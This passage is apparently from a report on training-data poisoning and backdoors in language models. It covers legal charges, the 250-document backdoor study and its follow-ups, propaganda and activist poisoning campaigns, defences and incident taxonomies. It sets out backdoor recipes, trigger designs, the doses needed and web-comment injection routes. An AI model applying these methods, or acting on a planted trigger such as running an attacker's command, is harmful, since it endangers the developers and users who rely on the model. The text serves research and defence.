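A planted backdoor is harder to fit under Article 286. The insider has altered data on the company's machines, which the article covers, but the training system still runs normally and produces a model that passes its tests. If the offence protects normal operation, as Yu and Song say, a defence lawyer could argue that nothing had stopped working. A prosecutor could answer that a system trained on corrupted data is not operating normally, and could count the cost of retraining as the loss. But the company would incur that cost only after discovering the backdoor.

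With poisoned web data and tampered copies, the attacker never enters the developer's systems, so Wang's case is of little help to prosecutors. A particular attack might still break some other law.

*大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, argues that it is uncertain which existing charges apply to large models. It proposes a new offence of unlawfully processing data, as part of an approach that covers a model's inputs, computation and outputs. The proposed offence would suit poisoned training data better than a charge about broken machines.

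The OECD's automated incident monitor lists Wang's deletion as an AI incident. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) gives economic harm to the company as the reason, but the explanation is machine-written and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The Beijing courts treated the deletion as an ordinary computer crime against a new kind of property.

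Article 286 punishes the person who does the damage but does not specify whom the company should warn. China has separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. In Wang's case, the company told the police, and prosecutors later used the case to educate other AI companies in the district. The Supreme People's Procuratorate publicised the case 23 months after the deletion. The delay did little harm because nobody outside the company was relying on the deleted files. If Wang had planted a backdoor in a model that the company then released, customers could have been using that model for most of those 23 months.

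## The 250-document poisoning experiment

Both Beijing cases involved people who could log in to company machines. Outsiders who want to tamper with a model usually have to get text into its training data, and researchers long assumed that they would need to control a certain percentage of that data. Since larger models train on more text, this implied that the largest models were the hardest to poison.

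In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich published evidence that, for at least one kind of backdoor, poisoning a larger model doesn't take more documents. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever the input contained a trigger, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

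The experiment tested only a fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, in models far smaller than today's leading ones. But the result bears directly on the poisoned web data case, in which a developer has to decide how much to worry about a few hundred bad pages in an enormous collection.

### Earlier work counted in percentages

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two practical ways to get text into a training set. The first exploits public datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pages separately. If a listed site's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and put new text at the old address. The second exploits sites such as Wikipedia, which dataset builders copy at intervals. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the dataset will include the edit even if a volunteer deletes it from the site the next day.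 According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens (words and fragments of words). That would have poisoned about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training set.

In a 2024 study, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and then gave the models ordinary further training. The backdoor that made a model produce gibberish survived, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. Zhang's team trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment couldn't show whether a larger dataset would dilute the poison.

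The medical misinformation experiment from the first section used no trigger. It also measured its dose as a share of the data, but that share was much smaller, at 0.001 percent.

Earlier research had suggested that size might not protect a model. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, including a model's weights). The larger models picked up harmful behaviour from less exposure to harmful data.

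### Seventy-two models

Souly's team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data at random positions, and ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random starting conditions.

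Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

The team measured success with perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a piece of text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ).

A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers had each model continue 300 unfamiliar passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

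The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The charts Anthropic published with the study show that doubling the dose mainly made the backdoor appear sooner. With 500 documents, the gibberish began between about a quarter of the way and just over halfway through training. With 250, it generally began around the midpoint or later. The final increases were similar, at roughly 355 to 460 for the higher dose and 240 to 500 for the lower.

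The same charts suggest that 250 is not a precise threshold. The 7 and 13 billion parameter models began to fail after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed 150 to 250. The team happened to test 100 and 250, and the minimum for this backdoor probably lies between them.

The extra runs with half and double the text showed that, for a model of fixed size, quadrupling the clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents the attack needed. This helps to explain the result, because if the team had only compared small models trained on little data with large models trained on a lot, the large models' ability to learn from fewer examples might have hidden the effect of dilution.

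A second set of experiments, with the model that switches to German, varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, but when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before adjusting its weights, each one had less effect. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. This requirement is unlikely to hinder an outsider much, since a few hundred pages scattered through a web-sized dataset will seldom land in the same batch.

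### 420,000 tokens

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, which is longer than the recipe suggests, probably because the models' own tokenizer splits random text into smaller pieces. The 250 documents therefore came to 420,000 tokens, about the length of a few novels. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data.

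The table compares this fixed number of documents with the number an attacker would need to poison 0.1 percent of the data, the share in Zhang's study. The last row is an extrapolation to a much larger dataset than Souly's team tested.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
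| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

An attacker who must poison a fixed percentage of the training data has more work to do as the dataset grows, and planting six million documents is a serious undertaking. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the work stays the same, while a larger dataset draws on more places where the attacker can plant text. Souly's team conclude that attacks become easier as models grow.

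That conclusion depends on the pattern continuing well beyond 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic wrote that this is unclear. Some coverage was less careful. Futurism wrote that "even far bigger models" needed only a few hundred documents. That is true of the four model sizes in the experiment, but readers could easily think that someone had tested a leading commercial model.

### Fewer than a hundred examples in fine-tuning

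The team repeated the test on fine-tuning, where an insider or contractor would have the best opportunity to poison the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. Even when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked.

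The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the backdoor to exceed an 80 percent success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

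success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

If the formula is right, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to get the same success rate on a dataset of 100,000 examples as on one of 1,000. The researchers caution that small changes in the data can lead to a different formula, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. The raw results also show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on the size of the dataset.

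Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, cut the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 percent from 90 to 20. Poison concentrated at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed weakened its effect. An insider planting a backdoor would do best to scatter the poisoned examples through the dataset, which also makes them harder to spot.

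### Clean training can remove a backdoor

In several of the study's cases, further training weakened or removed the backdoor, so poisoning does not necessarily corrupt a model permanently.

After planting the German backdoor, Souly's team continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run, the model at first sometimes switched to German after a string that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find before removing it.

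Fine-tuning worked better. When 100,000 clean examples followed the poison, they cut the success rate of Llama's backdoor to almost zero. The team also tried examples aimed at the bad behaviour, in which the user asks a question in German and the model replies in English. About a hundred of these cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 backdoor to below 30 percent, and 2,000 almost eliminated the German backdoor in the pretrained model. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing the trigger, but would need some idea of the hidden behaviour.

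Two papers from 2026 report different results on whether clean preference training deactivates a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes backdoors, planted during fine-tuning, that make a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) deactivated them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor, planted during pretraining, that worked on 92.0 percent of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after clean preference training and 92.7 percent after a final stage of trial-and-error learning.

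The results probably differed partly because of what the clean data taught. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly contradicts a backdoor that makes it accept them. In the second experiment, the clean data taught the model to use a computer and answer safely, and probably contained nothing that contradicted the planted rule. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary later training has removed a backdoor, but has no reason to think removal is impossible. If other methods fail, the developer can delete the poisoned documents and train the model again, though this is expensive.

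### More complex behaviour takes more poison

Souly's team left open whether harmful and complicated behaviours would need more examples than gibberish does. The evidence from 2026 suggests that they do.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is the most ambitious follow-up, although it isn't independent, since Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both studies. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The poisoned documents were written like technical manuals or forum answers and described a rule that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website.

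With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest model issued the command on 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols in text the agent was reading. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's reliability, because the researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt worked.

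The later team then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the weaker trigger. In a single run with 2,500, the backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 with which Souly's team reliably produced gibberish. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the agent's later training, but the difference in results is large enough that 250 should not be quoted as the number of documents needed for a dangerous backdoor.

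*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use a software tool. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But it never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and it worked often only with about 1,000 or more.

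| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Dose that worked | Lower dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 documents | 100 failed |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | Answering in German | 50 to 90 examples | Not reliable |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Secret use of a tool | About 1,000 examples | Fewer than 750 failed |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretraining | Running an attacker's command | About 500,000 documents | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts |

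The number of poisoned documents needed may well be fixed for each behaviour but differ between behaviours. That would fit all four results, but only the gibberish experiment varied the amount of pretraining data over a wide range. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that poisoning could teach a leading model to steal data.

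### From web page to training data

Souly's team put their documents directly into the training data, which a real outsider can't do. Two of the researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, wrote in a passage quoted by The Independent that it would be fairly easy to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Those articles would still have to get past Wikipedia's editors and a developer's filters. Anthropic argued that this had always been the attacker's main difficulty, rather than the number of documents.

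Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of success for one method, posting comments on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted fake comments into copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the software that prepares an open training set. The conversion to plain text kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of those were on pages that passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13 percent chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data.

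On that basis, Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments by the same arithmetic.

The attack may be harder than this for two reasons. First, the fake comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the effect of 250 documents. Second, some developers now use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf's team tried this, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, the kind Souly's team tested, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in an attack meant to change a model's beliefs.

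Those planted beliefs were also fragile in other ways. Graf's team trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, the poison raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas in the agent experiment larger models kept more of the backdoor. This may be because a vague preference behaves differently from an exact command. We can't infer much from either experiment about models hundreds of times larger.

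### Defences

Since standard tests rarely reveal a backdoor, a developer has to look for one deliberately. Filtering the data helps if the poison looks odd, as random tokens do. It is much less likely to catch the documents in the agent experiment, which read like ordinary technical manuals.

Some newer methods examine the model instead. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares four ways of drawing out a backdoor when the investigator has no access to the training data but knows what kind of behaviour to look for. Some poisoned models could be identified by unusual scores on truthfulness tests, or because they had become easier to jailbreak in general. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes training a model to neutralise backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. For agents, a developer can also check each command before it runs, which works regardless of how the model learned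 to issue it.

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* presents the 250-document result as a reason to build such defences. Anthropic went further and argued that publication helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. This argument is persuasive for developers who keep the data and carry out those inspections, but less reassuring for downstream users of open weights, who usually have only the model.

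### What belongs in a report

The share of bad data in a training set is a poor measure of how serious a backdoor is. A developer who finds 250 poisoned pages in a large dataset could truthfully report that they make up a few millionths of one percent of it, and a regulator would probably be reassured. A rule that exempted contamination below some percentage would exempt the entire incident.

The number of documents is a better measure, but it isn't enough by itself either. In one experiment 100 documents had no effect, and in another 2,500 had very little. The incident report should also describe what the documents were meant to teach the model, how much text they contained, and which stage of training they entered.

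The percentage of training text that is poisoned does matter when the attack has no trigger and makes the whole model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose. The relative increase was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

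The most useful evidence about a suspected backdoor is whether the finished model has learned it. A developer who has found the poisoned pages can often read the trigger in them and test it on the model. This won't always work, since researchers have taught models to respond to prompts that never appeared in the training data. But where the trigger is visible, the developer can run the test in minutes, before deciding whom to tell.

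## Attempts to poison public web data

Outside the laboratory, at least two groups seem to be trying to poison models through the web. A network of pro-Russian websites publishes millions of propaganda articles that almost nobody reads, and anti-AI activists serve corrupted material to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training.

Both groups have gotten false claims into AI-generated answers. In the clearest examples, though, the AI product found the claim by searching the web while answering. There is much less evidence that either group has changed a model's weights.

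### The Pravda network

The Pravda network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea administers it. The most widely cited report on it is *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, including at least 207 provably false claims.

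The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year. Yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, and its accounts on X averaged 23 followers. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

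That reading of the motive is plausible, but it relies heavily on the lack of readers. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs the network, and propagandists have reasons to boast. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

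### Three audits of chatbots

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It presented each story to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in April 2025, running four separate sessions with each one in Manchester and four in Bern. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned details so obscure that they appeared only on Pravda sites.

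The most recent audit is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard. In July 2026, the two organizations asked six chatbots 30 questions about newer false stories from Russia, China and Iran.

| Audit | Answers | Repeated the false claim | Linked to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 450 | 33.55% | 12% |
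| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 5% | 8% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 180 | About 25% repeated it or gave a muddled answer | Not reported separately |

The first two results differ so much partly because NewsGuard set a harder test. A third of its prompts tried to elicit misinformation, and some of these included instructions for evading the chatbot's safeguards. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated a claim and merely urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues reasonably object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts. They also say it didn't distinguish chatbots that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's scoring rules do make that distinction, but outsiders can't check how well its analysts applied them.

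Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from the obscure ones. Where mainstream outlets had covered a claim, the chatbots had better sources to use. Most of the 34 answers did not endorse the false claim, although about ten treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

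The data-void explanation convincingly accounts for where Pravda turns up, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will often be the only source on an obscure claim, and someone trying to influence chatbots would have good reason to target such subjects. The researchers accept that people can create data voids artificially. Their audit suggests that the network had little effect on well-covered subjects, although three prompts are a small sample.

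### Looked up or learned

A chatbot with web access can use retrieval, which means searching for pages and adding their text to the user's question before writing an answer. A false page can spoil that answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the company can fix the problem by blocking the site. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced bad AI summaries in Bing, the search engine no longer generated summaries for them.

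Text in the training data does change the weights, so it can influence answers even when the chatbot doesn't search the web. A company can't remove that influence by blocking a website. Only this second route is data poisoning in the strict sense.

Press reports often confuse retrieved data with training data. NewsGuard began its report by describing the infiltration of "retrieved data", though it later also discussed training data. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), turned this into a claim about training data.

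The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and ranked himself first. Chatbots were repeating the story within 24 hours. That is far too soon for them to have been trained on the page, so they must have found it through web search.

The same reasoning applies to much of the evidence on Pravda. One of the false stories in NPR's test blamed Ukraine for damage to a monastery that Russia had shelled in June 2026. NPR and NewsGuard collected the answers in mid-July, when the story was almost certainly too recent to be in any model's training data. A link to a Pravda article also suggests that the chatbot looked it up. NewsGuard found such links in 56 of its 450 answers, but classed about 150 as misinformation. The answers without links might reflect training, but a chatbot could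 also have picked up the claim from another site or gone along with a misleading question.

### Propaganda in the training data

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for direct evidence about training. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly Common Crawl release has about two billion items, so the Pravda articles are still a tiny share, though a tiny share can be enough for some attacks.

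DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned such material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model could continue it. This couldn't work for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab tried other propaganda instead:

- **RT.** The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
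- **Doppelgänger.** Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from a fake news site belonging to this Russian operation, but the model couldn't reproduce its articles.
- **Glassbridge.** This network of Chinese PR firms built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Some of the network's press releases used ordinary pages, and the model could recite one of them.

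Getting an article into the archive therefore doesn't guarantee that it gets into the model. Meta filters its data, and the design of a propaganda site can also keep its text out. A model might also learn an article's claims without being able to reproduce the article, which the test would miss.

DFRLab says that propaganda has "already compromised" training data, which is too strong a claim about Pravda. It also says that only a full retrain can remove poison from the weights, but further training on clean data weakened several of the backdoors in Souly's experiments.

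Developers can also remove the pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They believed they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda. NewsGuard doubts that blocking domains is enough, because the network keeps adding new ones and the same falsehoods appear on the sites it copies from. The network's content may also enter training data through other sites that link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources.

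The best evidence that political material on the web changes a model's weights comes from a study of Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training set for articles that the state had scripted or promoted. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

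The researchers then continued training a small open-weight model on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Training on other Chinese text also made its answers more favourable, but less so.

Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs. Commercial models completed 3 to 10 percent of distinctive phrases from state media. In a blind comparison, human judges rated a model's Chinese answer as more favourable to China than its English answer 75.3 percent of the time. Solomon Messing, one of the team, later checked whether the original results were out of date and reported that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

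The researchers acknowledge that each result could have a more innocent explanation. Together the results make a strong case, but the researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional. China's government was writing for its own citizens, and AI companies collected the articles along with other web text. State media can matter even more in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur.

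### Activists who poison on purpose

The activists are open about their aims. Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to make small changes to a picture before posting it. People can barely see the changes, but they make the picture harder for an AI model to learn from, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. An artist who alters only her own pictures may just want AI companies not to use them.

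Others want to damage the models. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, tries to get crawlers to collect material that will make AI models malfunction. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies, a claim Futurism repeated. If that is true, they are insiders using a method that requires no inside access.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities, explains how the project works. Its developer runs a web service that generates new corrupted code and text for every request. Owners of ordinary websites set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests to this service, while human visitors presumably see the normal page. The developer has released 11 new versions of the generator, which the websites start using automatically.

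Few people seem to attempt data poisoning. In the communities studied, most actions against AI targeted training data, mainly by disguising images. Only 4.6 percent involved data poisoning.

There is little evidence that the campaigns have damaged any model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers. The article's main example is that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages it has just retrieved, so this was probably the same trick as in the hot-dog case, and the example falls far short of supporting the headline.

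An article from The Conversation, reposted on SoylentNews as *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, compares poisoning to sabotage in past labour disputes and cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. But that finding concerns backdoors. It is harder for activists to make a model worse for everyone, and the size of a large developer's dataset gives it some protection against them.

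Smaller developers may have less protection against poisoning. TechRadar objects that the models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often have narrower training data and fewer security checks, so poisoning could hurt them more than it hurts ChatGPT. It gives no example. A model trained only on a hospital's own records would not be exposed to an activist's web page. The risk is greater when a hospital adapts an open-weight model trained on the public web. DFRLab thinks that smaller developers and those who release open weights are more likely to rely on public archives and less likely to filter them rigorously. If that is right, poisoning could harm patients while the companies the activists dislike filter most of it out.

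### What could a developer report?

A developer could find thousands of Pravda articles in its training data without anyone having broken into anything, as in the poisoned web data case. The Pravda network published the articles openly, and the developer chose to collect them or to use an archive that included them. Whether any law might still treat this as unauthorised access is a separate question.

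The developer would also struggle to measure the articles' effect. They contain no trigger to test. If the model repeats the story about biological laboratories, it might have learned it from Pravda, from RT or from people who repeated it elsewhere. In the Chinese study, only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. To isolate Pravda's effect, the developer would have to train a second model without its articles and compare the two, which is very expensive for a large model.

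Intent is also a poor test of what developers should report. Chinese state media probably changed models without anyone planning it, while the Pravda network may have intended to change them and failed. If only deliberate poisoning were reportable, developers would have to guess why outsiders published a text, but a rule that included any false or slanted training data would apply to every model trained on the open web.

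It would be more useful for developers to tell each other where they found suspicious material and how it reached them than to share the material itself. For the Pravda network, they could share a list of domains, if someone keeps it up to date. Copies of pages corrupted by Poison Fountain would have limited use because the service generates different text each time. Other developers would need to know which sites use it or how to recognise its output.

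In their investigations, NewsGuard, DFRLab, and Waight and colleagues tested for propaganda rather than hidden triggers, and none reported a backdoor from web data in a deployed commercial model. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, and a company that found a backdoor might remove it without telling anyone. The public record is therefore weak evidence that such an attack has never succeeded.

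## How incident taxonomies classify poisoning and sabotage

Whether a tampered training run enters the public record depends partly on what the record-keepers collect. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news and documents about AI failures, collect cases in which an AI system has harmed or might harm someone or something. Security organisations mostly collect attack techniques and software flaws, whether or not anyone has suffered from them. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether an event belongs in the record.

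### Schemes that count harm

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, give the OECD's definitions in full. An AI incident is an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
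- harm to property, communities or the environment

For an AI hazard, it is enough that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms.

According to the notes attached to these definitions, harm can happen during development, before a system's release. Perset and Aranda give the example of training on proprietary material, which could infringe copyright. They count an organisation's financial losses as harm to property. They also write that a hazard can lie in "elements of the design, training, and operating context" of a system, and they treat near misses as hazards.

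The OECD has also designed a form for reporting these events. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists its 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Someone reporting the planted backdoor could fill in most of the form easily, since the severity options include "hazard", the harm types include "economic/property", and there is an optional box for incidents linked to training data.

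The mandatory question about how the AI system relates to the incident has six named options: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. None describes an attack on the system. Intentional misuse means that someone used a working system to do harm. Human error includes a data scientist training a model on flawed data, but sabotage is deliberate. Perset and colleagues don't claim that their list is exhaustive, but a person reporting sabotage would have to choose "other" and explain, and anyone who later wanted to count such cases would have to search through free text.

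The gap probably reflects the form's sources, none of which is a security catalogue. Perset and colleagues built the form from the OECD's own classification of AI systems, its incident monitor, its portal on product recalls, and the AI Incident Database.

The AI Incident Database has a stricter test of causation. Its current rules, dated 1 October 2026, are in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "to people, property, or the environment where an AI system is implicated". Editors decide whether a system is implicated by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority.

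In one of the guide's examples, which is similar to the wasted run, a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of ordinary weaknesses in access control. Atherton and McGregor put this outside the database's scope because AI is "the purpose of the program, not the implicated mechanism".

The database also has an "AI issue" category for harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". A newly discovered vulnerability normally goes there. It becomes an incident when attackers exploit it to cause harm, or when a real target narrowly escapes harm. This second case, a near harm, counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. By the same logic, if a customer's engineer catches a backdoored model's insecure code in review, that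 could be a near harm, but it usually wouldn't be if the model's own safety filter blocked the code.

### Catalogues of techniques and flaws

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The entry "Poison Training Data" covers altering data or labels so that a model trained on them learns what the attacker wants. The entry "Manipulate AI Model" covers changes to the model itself.

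A taxonomy can include a technique because researchers have shown that it works, so readers can't tell from the entry on poisoning how many companies have suffered such an attack.

ATLAS does have case studies, which MITRE labels as incidents or exercises. One incident is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages in 2016. PoisonGPT, from 2023, is labeled an exercise. The French company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. This is almost identical to the tampered copy example, except that the company did it to demonstrate the danger. Atherton and McGregor would normally keep it out of the incident collection, because they exclude security demonstrations that caused no harm and put no outsider at credible risk.

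The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker can control. It separates poisoning that degrades a model generally (an attack on availability) from poisoning that targets particular inputs or plants a backdoor (attacks on integrity). Model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model directly, has its own heading. The things an attacker might control include source code as well as training data, so NIST's taxonomy is the only one of these catalogues with an obvious place for an insider who rewrites the training program.

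OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks risks for people who build applications on language models. Data and Model Poisoning is the fourth category in its 2025 list. The entry covers data manipulated at several stages, from pretraining to the material a finished application looks up, as well as harmful models on public download sites. The ranking is meant to help builders decide what to guard against and, like ATLAS, does not count events.

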